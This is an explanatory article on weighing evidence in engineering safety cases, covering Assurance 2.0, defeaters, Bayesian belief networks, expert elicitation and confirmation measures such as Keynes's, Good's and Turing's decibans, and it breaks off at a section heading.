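# Weighing evidence in a safety case: confirmation measures and thresholds for acceptance

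## Safety cases and the probability needed to weigh evidence

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use. The organisation that builds or runs a hazardous system, such as a nuclear reactor or a warship, writes the case to explain why people should believe it will not do serious harm. In ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of its online safety guidance, the UK Ministry of Defence says that almost all highly complex industries are now regulated through safety cases. Engineers widely quote the Ministry's definition, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. When the argument concerns security or another property instead of safety, engineers call it an assurance case.

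Every safety case ultimately rests on test results, inspections and analyses, which rarely prove anything outright. Somebody has to judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports a claim, and whether that support is strong enough. Philosophers have proposed formulas for the strength of support since at least 1921, when John Maynard Keynes published one. Two computer scientists, Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International, have brought these formulas into safety engineering as part of a method they call Assurance 2.0.

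### Who writes the case and who judges it

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls the organisation responsible for a nuclear site the dutyholder. Under ONR's *Safety cases*, the guide its inspectors now use, the dutyholder owns the safety case and remains legally responsible for it, whoever drafted it. Inspectors assess whether the case is adequate. They should not insist on a particular notation or layout, only on a logical argument supported by evidence. ONR introduced the guide in June 2026 to replace two older ones. *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR's announcement of the change, says that some safety cases had become paperwork produced mainly for the regulator and that they should go back to being working documents for running a plant safely.

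Developers have to explore every part of a safety case, while assessors can be more selective. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes assessors as needing to understand why the system is supposed to be safe, without rebuilding the argument. They examine the details only where something worries them, and may also commission their own analyses. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating such reviews, describes the common problem that a case's writer may assume reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do. For example, a developer may find it obvious that a test campaign was sufficient, but an outside reviewer can check that judgement only if the developer has written down the reasons.

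### Claims, argument steps and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an observation, measurement, test result or analysis offered to support a claim. Argument steps connect evidence to claims, and lower claims to higher ones. A diagram of the whole case looks like an upside-down tree, with the claim of safety at the top and evidence at the tips.

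*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a developer who wants to claim that a program has no unreachable code, meaning code that never runs in normal operation, such as a debugging routine that somebody disabled and left in place. Such code is a hazard because a fault elsewhere can cause it to run, with unpredictable results. The evidence is a record of tests that engineers derived from the program's requirements, including a measurement of how much of the code the tests exercised.

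The argument goes from the record to the claim in two steps. The first leads to a measured claim, which states only what the evidence is, here that the tests achieved the specified coverage. The second leads from there to a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for safety, here that the program has no unreachable code. This second step rests on the reasoning that if tests drawn from the requirements exercise all of the code, no stray code remains for a fault to activate.

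That reasoning holds only under certain conditions. In particular, the engineers must have measured coverage on the executable code rather than the source code. Such a condition is a side-claim and needs its own support. Once the useful claim is established, it can serve with many others as a subclaim in the argument that the software is correct. The correctness of the software in turn supports a claim about the safety of the aircraft or plant that uses it.

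### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) trace structured safety cases to the 1970s and the main notations for them to the 1990s. They argue that the steps in these arguments are often too loose. Many steps in current practice are inductive, which in this field means that the subclaims strongly suggest the parent claim but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the interior steps, those that lead from claims to further claims, to be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if the subclaims and the side-claim are true.

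C. Michael Holloway devised an everyday example for teaching that shows the difference. A teenager wants his father to let a friend, Tim, drive him to a football game, and offers a case that Tim is a safe driver. Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a good reputation as a driver, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. The trip could still be dangerous even if all four subclaims were true. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) identifies one gap, the lack of any claim about the condition of Tim's car.

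To close gaps like this one, the case's author adds the missing subclaim, or a side-claim that nothing is missing. An argument that a plant is safe because its engineers have dealt with each hazard on a list needs a side-claim that the list is complete and that the engineers considered the hazards in combination as well as individually. Nobody can prove this side-claim, but the author can offer evidence that competent people carefully applied a recognised method of hazard analysis. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, acknowledges that this only moves the doubt from the reasoning to the evidence, where somebody can examine it. Rushby thinks that is a real gain, since with an inductive step nobody has to show how large the gap is. As a result, nearly all of the uncertainty in the case is in the evidence.

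Because the argument's steps are deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby can use two terms from logic. An argument is valid if the top claim must be true when all the premises are. Soundness, which is a yes-or-no property, also requires that the people assessing the argument accept its premises as true.

### Defeaters and indefeasibility

A team that builds a case for its own system will tend to notice whatever supports it. As a counterweight, Assurance 2.0 asks developers and reviewers to hunt for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a step or a piece of evidence. Rushby takes over a classification from the literature on argument, and all of its types could turn up in the software example:

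- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. Someone finds a disabled debugging routine in the program.
- An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the step. The engineers measured coverage on the source code, so the claim about the running program does not follow.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The test records belong to an earlier version of the software.

The team must respond to each defeater. Investigation may show that the defeater is a false alarm, or lead the team to change the system or the argument. Some doubts remain because the world is uncertain. For example, a third fault may occur in a system designed to tolerate only two. The team may accept such a defeater as a residual doubt if it has considered how likely the event is and how bad the consequences would be, and has recorded its decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies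 the same rule to advanced AI systems, and treats a case as incomplete until the team has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

Dismissed defeaters deserve the most suspicion, because a team can pad its case with weak objections and then dismiss them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends a written rationale for every defeater, especially a dismissed one, so that reviewers can audit the reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a count of resolved defeaters can be gamed. They prefer to judge the search for defeaters by its method and diligence, as engineers already judge a hazard analysis.

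The search can stop when the case is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. The idea comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Bertrand Russell described a person who sees a clock showing two o'clock and believes that is the time. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has a reason for the belief, but it is true by luck, and learning that the clock had stopped would destroy the reason. Rushby's lesson for engineers is that the justification was too weak because it did not address the possibility of a faulty clock.

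Rushby concedes that nobody can know they have thought of everything, so he settles for a weaker form of the criterion, in which we cannot *imagine* any new information that would change our minds. He thinks the test's main merit is that it is demanding, because a team must argue that it has looked everywhere. But what a team can imagine depends on who is in it and how they searched. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and Hunter, 2025) describes the search for defeaters as still unstructured, and offers seven broad categories as a start towards a standard method. Until such a method is in common use, two teams could both declare a case indefeasible after searches of very different quality.

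### Where logic runs out

The deductive part of the argument treats its premises as true, whereas evidence only makes a claim more or less probable. In the software example, the program may still contain unreachable code even if the test record is complete and the coverage figure is accurate, perhaps because the theory linking coverage to reachability contains a mistake. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes evidence as a bridge from observation to logic, whose strength cannot be judged by the methods of logic.

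A person has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to treat a claim as true. In Assurance 2.0, they use a confirmation measure, which is a formula for how much the evidence supports the claim, and an acceptance threshold, which is the minimum support required. A claim that meets the threshold becomes a premise in the argument and is treated the same as every other premise.

Some faults in evidence must be dealt with before weighing starts. If the engineers tested the wrong version of the program, the tests are worthless as evidence, however many they ran. Rushby calls this a noetic defeater and requires the team to eliminate it. Weighing applies to what Rushby calls graduated weaknesses, which the team can reduce by degrees. For example, if testing covers too few cases, the team can run more tests or add another kind of evidence, such as static analysis (automatic inspection of code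 without running it).

Much depends on where the threshold lies, but calling a case "sound" doesn't show where it was set. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a team could lower the threshold, collect less evidence to match, and still have a sound case, although everyone ought to be less confident in it. They add that people often balance cost against confidence informally, if they state the balance at all. To state it openly, people need some probability.

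### Prior, posterior and likelihood

A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something. An engineer who assigns 0.9 to "this program has no unreachable code" is describing their own state of knowledge, not a frequency, because there is only one program and it either has such code or does not. Subjective probabilities must still obey the ordinary rules of probability, so the same engineer must assign 0.1 to the claim that the program does have unreachable code.

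C stands for the claim, ¬C for the counterclaim and E for the evidence. The prior, P(C), is the probability of the claim before the evidence is considered. The posterior, P(C|E), is its probability afterwards; the upright bar means "given". The likelihoods are P(E|C), the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|¬C), the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. P(C|E) and P(E|C) are easy to confuse, and they can differ greatly. Bloomfield and Rushby consider likelihoods easier to estimate than posteriors, because it is simpler to ask what we would observe if the system were sound or faulty than to reason backwards from the observation.

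Bayes' theorem connects these quantities:

P(C|E) = P(E|C) × P(C) / P(E)

The awkward term is P(E), the probability of seeing the evidence whether or not the claim is true. It disappears if we write the same equation for the counterclaim and divide one by the other:

P(C|E) / P(¬C|E) = [P(C) / P(¬C)] × [P(E|C) / P(E|¬C)]

The ratio of a claim's probability to its counterclaim's is the claim's odds. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and to turn odds back into a probability one divides them by one plus the odds, so that 4 becomes 4/5. The last factor in the equation is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more expected the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In words:

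posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it can't help decide between the claim and its counterclaim, however impressive it looks on its own.

### The medical test

The standard illustration, which Bloomfield and Rushby also use, is a test for a disease that 1% of a population has. The test detects every case, but it also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. If someone from this population tests positive, how probable is it that they have the disease?

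The prior odds of disease are 1 to 99. A positive result is certain if the person is ill and has a probability of 0.1 if the person is healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.1, or 10. The posterior odds are therefore 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 people, all 10 who have the disease test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who are healthy, so 10 of the 109 people who test positive are ill.

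Most people guess far higher, with an average answer of 85% in the experiments that Bloomfield and Rushby cite. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, because people seem to ignore how rare the disease is. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a kinder reading, in which people correctly notice that the positive result strongly supports the diagnosis and give a large number to express that support, although the question was about probability. Either way, they want the people who build and judge safety cases to be explicit about whether they mean support or probability, and to apply Bayes' theorem when they need a probability.

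Both quantities matter when deciding whether to treat a claim as true. The positive result raised the probability of disease about ninefold, so it is substantial evidence. Yet a doctor who assumed that the patient was ill after every such result would be wrong about ten times in eleven. In a group where half the people have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so a positive result on the same test gives posterior odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of illness of about 91%. The likelihood ratio is 10 in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

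## Expressing confidence in a single piece of evidence

A medical test gives a plain answer, and researchers can measure how often it is wrong. A software test campaign produces thousands of log entries, and people have to agree on how to interpret them and whether to trust them before they can apply Bayes' theorem.

### From test records to a useful claim

Bloomfield and Rushby regard test records as only data until someone connects them to a claim. They treat the whole test campaign as the evidence, not each test, because the claims are about totals, such as the claim that every requirement has a test. If engineers change the software and rerun some of the tests, they have to recalculate the totals and check that the claim still holds.

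The results also need a provenance, a record of how the engineers obtained them. For testing, it covers the versions of the software and its requirements, the test equipment, how the engineers generated the tests and measured coverage, and the oracle, which is the means of judging whether a test passed, such as a table of expected outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest binding this record to the results, perhaps under a cryptographic checksum, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the contents. Reviewers can then examine the package separately, which keeps details of test equipment out of the main argument.

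The measured claim should not go beyond what the evidence package shows. To get from a measured claim, such as "no failures in 5,000 tests", to a useful claim, such as "the system is 99% reliable", the team needs a theory of what the measurement shows. One such theory is that full test coverage shows there is no unreachable code. Bloomfield and Rushby want specialists to develop and review such theories independently of any one system, so that many safety cases can cite them. Each case must still show that the theory fits its own system.

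### Wald and the bombers

A well-known story from the Second World War shows what happens when people skip the theory. The US Army Air Force asked the Statistical Research Group in New York where to add armour to its planes. Engineers had counted the bullet holes in damaged planes and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage, 1.55 on the fuel system and 1.11 on the engines. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the group, realised that the armour belonged on the engines, because all the figures came from planes that had returned and planes with badly damaged engines had presumably crashed. From the counts alone, the fuselage had seemed to need armour most.

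Bloomfield and Rushby explain the error as a confusion between a useful claim and a measured claim. The useful claim, that armour on the fuselage would save the most planes, is about survival. The counts support only a measured claim about damage. Bloomfield and Rushby propose rewording the measured claim to say that the fuselage is the part that can survive the heaviest damage, which leads almost directly to Wald's advice. But this rewording goes beyond the measurement, because the records show only that returning planes had more holes in the fuselage than in the engines. Concluding that the fuselage can take more damage also requires assuming that enemy fire hit all parts about equally, and the argument should include that assumption as a side-claim.

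Some of the story may be legend. Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that Wald's surviving memoranda contain no advice about armour. However, W. Allen Wallis, who also worked in the group, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald assumed "on good evidence" that hits were evenly spread. His account supports the main point of the story, though not the scene in which Wald corrects the generals.

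The memoranda are a better model for a safety case than the legend because they set out the assumptions. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980, a posthumous reprint) works through an example in which 400 planes set out and 380 return. Of the returning planes, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, and 8 have between three and five. These counts are measured claims. The useful claim concerns the chance that a hit brings down a plane, which nobody can observe directly because the data don't include hits on the 20 lost planes.

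Wald assumed that every lost plane was shot down, that each hit was equally dangerous however many had come before, and that the mission was typical. He then imagined the enemy firing dummy bullets, so that every plane came home. If q is the chance of surviving a single hit, a fraction q² of the planes hit twice survive in reality, so dividing the observed share of planes with two hits by q² gives the share that would have come home with two hits from dummy bullets. The shares for one to five hits must add up to 20%, since 80% of the planes were never hit:

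0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The solution is q = 0.851, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. On this estimate, about 12 of the 20 lost planes were brought down by the first hit and 5 by the second. The result depends on the side-claims being true. If some of the 20 planes had run out of fuel, a possibility that Casselman raises, the 15% estimate would be too high.

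### The confidence formula

Bloomfield and Rushby first check that the evidence is weighty enough to accept. After that, they express confidence in the useful claim as a posterior probability, adjusted for the side-claim. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula as:

confidence in useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in side-claim

Assessors or subject-matter experts estimate the first factor. The second comes from the argument and evidence that support the side-claim. For some side-claims it can only be 1 or 0. In the unreachable-code example, the engineers either measured coverage on the executable code or they didn't, and if they didn't, the formula gives zero confidence. Other side-claims, such as that a list of hazards is complete, can be held with partial confidence.

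The formula treats the measured claim as certain, because the claim only describes the evidence. Anyone who doubts the description can multiply by a third factor, their confidence in the measured claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with 0.8 for the measured claim, 0.95 for the inference from test coverage to reachable code, and 0.9 for the side-claim. The product is 0.684, so there is about one chance in three that the useful claim is unsupported, even though each figure is fairly high.

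That result is somewhat cautious, because the formula leaves out the possibility that a program has no unreachable code even though its engineers measured coverage in the wrong way. It can also be too cautious if assessors count the same doubt twice. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors consider provenance either as part of the posterior or in a separate side-claim. If an assessor has already lowered the posterior because the test equipment was unreliable, a side-claim about the equipment should not lower confidence again.

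A single probability also cannot distinguish an assessor who has strong evidence on both sides from one who has hardly any evidence. Other methods, such as Dempster–Shafer theory and Jøsang's opinion triangle, record ignorance separately from disbelief.

### A network for software testing

The posterior is hard to estimate directly when several things might have gone wrong together. Assessors can instead build it up from smaller judgements with a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. A computer program then calculates the posterior from these tables.

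Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to examine the claim C that a system is correct, given the evidence E that it passed its tests. Engineers derive both the system and the test oracle from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can spoil both. The network starts from these assumptions:

- The specification has a 99% chance of being correct.
- If the specification is correct, the system has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is faulty, the chance is 50%.
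- If the specification is correct, the oracle has a 95% chance of being correct. If it is faulty, the chance is 2%.

The probability of passing the tests depends on both the system and the oracle:

| | Correct oracle | Bad oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
| Incorrect system | 5% | 30% |

The prior follows from the first two assumptions. The system can be correct with a correct specification or, by luck, with a faulty one, so

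P(C) = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.9851

Before any testing, then, the model is already 98.5% confident that the system is correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that a correct system passes with probability 98.53% and an incorrect one with probability 33.07%, and that a system which has passed is correct with probability 99.49%. The inputs they print instead give 97.26%, 14.05% and 99.78%. The published figures follow if an incorrect system with a bad oracle passes with probability 6/7, or about 86%, instead of 30%, and if the chance of a correct oracle is 97.55% with a correct specification and 1.2% with a faulty one. Those last two values are the averages that result when the network includes a further check, on whether the specification is testable, whose outcome is not yet known.

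A population of 10,000 systems with these values illustrates why incorrect systems pass so often. Of these, 9,900 have a correct specification, but 99 of them are still incorrect. The other 100 have a faulty specification, and 50 of them are incorrect. A third of the 149 incorrect systems therefore have a faulty specification, although only 1% of all systems do. A faulty specification also nearly always produces a bad oracle, which passes most incorrect systems. About 49 of the 149 incorrect systems pass their tests, and 44 of those 49 were judged by a bad oracle.

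Of the 9,851 correct systems, 9,706 pass. A system that passes is very likely to be correct because correct systems are so common. Failure is less informative than one might expect, because about 145 correct systems fail, compared with 100 incorrect ones, which means that 59% of the systems that fail are correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the oracle is the weak point. Since it is difficult to assess an oracle directly, they propose checking first that the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to reveal whether it is correct. They suppose that a correct specification does well on this check 95% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. When a correct specification does well, the oracle has a 99% chance of being correct, and when it does badly the chance is 70%. With a faulty specification the oracle is almost always bad, whatever the check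 finds. If the team begins testing only after the specification has done well, the results improve:

| | Without the check | After a good result on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that the system is correct | 98.51% | 98.90% |
| Probability that a correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Probability that an incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Probability that a system is correct if it passes | 99.49% | 99.85% |
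| Probability that a system is correct if it fails | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The check raises the prior a little because faulty specifications usually do badly on it. Its main benefit is to remove most of the cases in which the specification and the oracle are both wrong. Among incorrect systems, the share with a correct oracle rises from 65% to 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that similar reasoning may lie behind DO-178C, the guidance for civil aircraft software, which requires developers to ensure that each low-level requirement can be verified.

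*Bayesian Belief Nets* (Rushby, 2008) describes a more elaborate analysis by Bev Littlewood and David Wright, in which doubts about the oracle sometimes caused additional successful tests to reduce confidence in the system. A long run without failures may mean that the system is excellent, but it may also mean that the oracle can't recognise a failure. If the extra tests support the second explanation more than the first, confidence in the system falls.

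### Where the numbers come from

Bloomfield and Rushby say that the probabilities in their network were "plucked from the air" and are not realistic. In a real safety case, assessors or subject-matter experts would have to supply them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts could set a pointer on a coloured scale or choose from a list of phrases with fixed values: certain (1), very confident (0.99), confident (0.9), neutral (0.5), surprised (0.1) and very surprised (0.01). Such a list is convenient but coarse, with no value between 0.99 and 1, so an expert could not use it to distinguish the network's two posteriors, 99.49% and 99.85%.

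Fixed values prevent one kind of misunderstanding. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the officials who planned the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But numbers can also mislead. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, engineers were seriously worried about how its O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too optimistic.

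Structured elicitation is a way of asking several experts for probabilities while limiting their influence on one another. Each expert first makes an estimate alone, so that the most senior person doesn't set the figure for everyone. The experts then compare their reasons, often finding that they understood the question differently, and revise their estimates. A facilitator averages the revised figures or helps the group agree on one. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer consensus.

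The facilitator can also test the experts' calibration by asking questions with known answers. If an expert is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the statements to which they assign a 90% probability turn out to be true. Experts often do worse, usually because they are too confident. Some methods therefore give more weight to experts who score well on the test.

Calibration is hardest to check at the very high probabilities that safety cases need. Suppose an expert is right 98.5% of the time when claiming to be 99.5% sure. This expert is wrong three times as often as they claim, but in 100 test questions they would make only 1.5 mistakes on average, compared with 0.5 for a well-calibrated expert. Chance could easily account for a difference that small.

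Another check is whether an expert's answers agree with one another, although consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose an assessor gives a claim a probability of 0.5 before seeing the evidence and 0.9 afterwards, making the claim 1.8 times as probable. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence must also be 1.8 times as probable if the claim is true as it is overall. If the assessor puts those two probabilities at 0.9 and 0.75, the ratio is only 1.2, and at least one of the four numbers has to change. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend giving assessors this kind of feedback. They also want assessors to estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, because that makes them consider the opposing view. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* likewise notes the value of asking experts to look at the evidence from several such angles.

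Experts must also decide what to include in the network and how to connect it. Rushby tried to reproduce a published network about a car crash in the Netherlands, in which the driver accused the passenger of pulling the handbrake. Some of the probability tables made no sense, others had missing entries, and he could not obtain the published results. As he studied the network, he kept finding other plausible ways to build it. That network covered a single accident, whereas Rushby mentions a nuclear plant in Korea whose certification used a network of 80 variables.

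Many practitioners distrust numerical measures of confidence. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber report doubts that a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number" and that quantitative methods give trustworthy results. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the exact values often matter less than the relationships between them, which assessors can explore by changing the inputs. This is a good argument for using the network to decide what to do next, such as whether to check the specification before testing, but a weaker one for trusting the figure of 99.49%, which depends directly on the inputs.

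### A high posterior from a weak test

Even if reliable experts had supplied every input, the posterior of 99.49% would be a poor measure of the quality of the tests. An incorrect system passes them a third of the time, so a correct system is only about three times as likely to pass. The prior odds were 66 to 1 in favour of the claim, and passing the tests raised them to about 197 to 1. An assessor who accepted the same two pass rates but started 50% confident in the claim would end up only 75% confident.

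Much better tests would barely raise the posterior. With the inputs as Bloomfield and Rushby print them, an incorrect system passes 14% of the time instead of 33%, yet the posterior rises by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if every system passed the tests, the assessor would still be 98.5% confident that the system was correct.

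## Confirmation measures and how to calculate them

A high posterior may come almost entirely from the prior, so Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by both the posterior and how much difference the evidence made, which they calculate with a confirmation measure.

The posterior can also hide strong evidence against a claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's testing network, the assessor is 98.5% confident that the system is correct before testing, and 59% confident after it fails its tests. A drop that large makes the failure strong evidence against correctness, although 59% on its own looks like mild support for it.

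A confirmation measure is positive if the evidence makes the claim more probable, negative if it makes the claim less probable, and zero if it leaves the probability unchanged. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed many such measures, which differ in what they compare and in which probabilities the assessor has to estimate.

People also confuse support with probability when they compare two claims. In one experiment, psychologists described Linda as a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. As with the medical test, Bloomfield and Rushby think that people were judging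 support rather than probability, and the description supports the second claim better.

A less probable claim can have far more support than a more probable one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of Linda being a bank teller is 1% with or without the description, but that the description raises the share of such tellers who are active feminists from 10% to 60%. The probability that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist then rises sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%, while the probability that she is a bank teller stays at 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby would still not accept the combined claim in a safety case, because they want evidence for each part of a claim and nothing in the description suggests that Linda works in a bank.

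### Comparing the claim before and after the evidence

One simple measure divides the posterior by the prior and takes the logarithm (to base 10 here, although any base will do):

Keynes: log [P(C|E) / P(C)]

Bloomfield and Rushby name this measure after Keynes (1921), who used the ratio without the logarithm in *A Treatise on Probability* and called it the "coefficient of influence" of the evidence on the claim. He credited the theorems he proved about it to unpublished notes by the logician W. E. Johnson. With the logarithm, a ratio of 1 (no change) becomes 0, favourable evidence has a positive value, and unfavourable evidence has a negative one. In the medical example, a positive test raised the probability of disease from 1% to 9.17%, so the ratio is 9.17 and its logarithm is 0.96.

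To use this formula, an assessor has to estimate how probable the claim was before the evidence and how probable it is now. Anyone who finds it easier to think about the evidence can use the likelihood form:

Keynes, likelihood form: log [P(E|C) / P(E)]

In the likelihood form, the assessor estimates how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, P(E|C), and how probable it is overall, P(E). The two forms must give the same answer, as Keynes proved in the *Treatise*. A positive medical test is certain if the person is ill and has an overall probability of 10.9%, so the ratio is 1/0.109, which is again 9.17. Because P(E|C) cannot exceed 1, the ratio can be large only if P(E) is small. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that assessors should favour evidence that would be surprising if the claim were not true.

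Another option is to subtract the prior instead of dividing by it:

Eells: P(C|E) − P(C)

The assessor needs the same two estimates as for Keynes's first formula. In the medical example the result is 0.08, or about eight percentage points. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the measure to the philosopher Ellery Eells in 1982, but Festa and Cevolani credit it to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose book on probability first appeared in 1950. Keynes had already noted in 1921 that the logician Hugh McColl used the same difference and called it the "dependence" of one statement on another.

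The formula that Bloomfield and Rushby name after Carnap, and date to 1962, is a different one:

Carnap: P(C∧E) − P(C) × P(E)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The first term is the probability that the claim is true and the evidence occurs. The second is what that probability would be if the claim and the evidence were independent. In the medical example, 1% of people are ill and test positive, compared with 0.109% if illness and test results were unrelated, so the measure is about 0.009. It equals the Eells measure multiplied by P(E). Its maximum is 0.25, which it reaches only if the claim starts at even odds and the evidence occurs exactly when the claim is true. An assessor has to estimate how probable the claim and the evidence are, both separately and together.

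The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure that also starts from the prior and the posterior:

Shogenji: 1 − log P(C|E) / log P(C)

Shogenji's measure is 0 for irrelevant evidence and 1 for proof. It equals Keynes's measure divided by the largest value Keynes's measure could have for the same prior. If a claim starts at 1%, evidence can at most raise it to 100%, a hundredfold increase with a base-10 logarithm of 2. Keynes's measure for the medical test is 0.96, so Shogenji's measure is 0.96/2 = 0.48.

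### Comparing the claim with its counterclaim

The measure that Bloomfield and Rushby use most in their later work is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, named after the British statistician I. J. Good:

Good: log [P(E|C) / P(E|¬C)]

The assessor estimates how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The same number also measures the change in the odds, because the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If O stands for odds, taking logarithms of both sides gives

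log O(C|E) = log O(C) + Good(C,E)

In the odds form of the measure, the log odds after the evidence therefore equal the log odds before it plus the weight of the evidence.

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good derives the formula from three requirements, using a trial as his example. The first is that the weight depends only on the probability of the evidence if the accused is guilty and its probability if the accused is innocent, because he cannot see what else could bear on it. The second is that the final probability of guilt depends only on the initial probability and the weight. Together, these two requirements mean that the weight must rise and fall with the likelihood ratio. The third is that the weights of successive pieces of evidence add up, which leads to the logarithm. Anyone who prefers the Keynes or Eells measure would have to reject the first requirement, because those measures also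 depend on the prior.

John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published a measure in 1952 that needs the same two estimates as Good's:

Kemeny–Oppenheim: [P(E|C) − P(E|¬C)] / [P(E|C) + P(E|¬C)]

Dividing the top and bottom by P(E|¬C) turns this into the likelihood ratio minus one, divided by the likelihood ratio plus one. It therefore ranks evidence in the same order as Good's measure, but on a scale from −1 to 1. A fixed scale is easy to read, but the scores for strong evidence are close together near the top. Likelihood ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000 become 0.82, 0.98 and 0.998.

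### Turing, Good and the deciban

Good learned to weigh evidence at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he joined Alan Turing's section in May 1941. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) describes their work on Naval Enigma, the German navy's cipher machine. Its operators used three wheels from a set of eight, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible orders. The British had built the Bombes, electromechanical machines that searched for Enigma settings, to deal with the 60 orders used by the German army and air force, and 336 was too many for them. Turing devised a statistical method called Banburismus to identify the right-hand wheel, which would leave 42 possible orders.

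In such an attack, each possible setting of the machine was a hypothesis and the intercepted text was the evidence. The codebreakers calculated how many times more probable the text was under one setting than under the alternative. Turing called this ratio the factor in favour of the hypothesis. He replied "I suppose so" when Good told him that the method was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem.

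Turing used logarithms so that his staff could add instead of multiplying. As Good (1979) recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, they entered the results on tens of thousands of sheets printed in the town of Banbury, and Turing accordingly named the unit of weight the ban. One ban corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, by analogy with the decibel:

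weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀ [P(E|C) / P(E|¬C)]

Good could not explain the name in his 1950 book on weighing evidence because the codebreaking was still secret. Zabell points out that Good instead presented the unit as one Turing had borrowed from acoustics and electrical engineering. Good began to reveal his wartime work only in 1976. He also found that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had written about the logarithm of such a ratio before Turing, in 1878, calling it "weight of evidence".

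These approximate conversions cover most needs:

| Likelihood ratio | 5/4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decibans | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 20 |

Evidence against the claim has the same values with a minus sign. Good illustrates this with a die that is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six one time in three. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six adds 3 decibans to the claim that the die is loaded. Any other result is only four-fifths as probable with the loaded die, so it subtracts 1 deciban. Ten throws with four sixes therefore provide 12 − 6 = 6 decibans, and somebody who began with even odds should now give about 4 to 1 that the die is loaded. The weights can be added because the throws are independent. Good's *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* requires the pieces of evidence to be independent both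 if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

Decibans can also express prior odds. In the medical example, the prior odds of 1 to 99 are about −20 decibans. The positive test adds 10, giving about −10 decibans, or odds of about 1 to 10.

I. J. Good thought that a deciban was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that a person could perceive, much as a decibel is about the smallest perceptible change in loudness. He gives no measurements to support the comparison. If he is right, an assessor has little reason to report weights to a fraction of a deciban. One deciban of evidence raises a probability of 50% to about 56%.

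### Keynes's other kind of weight

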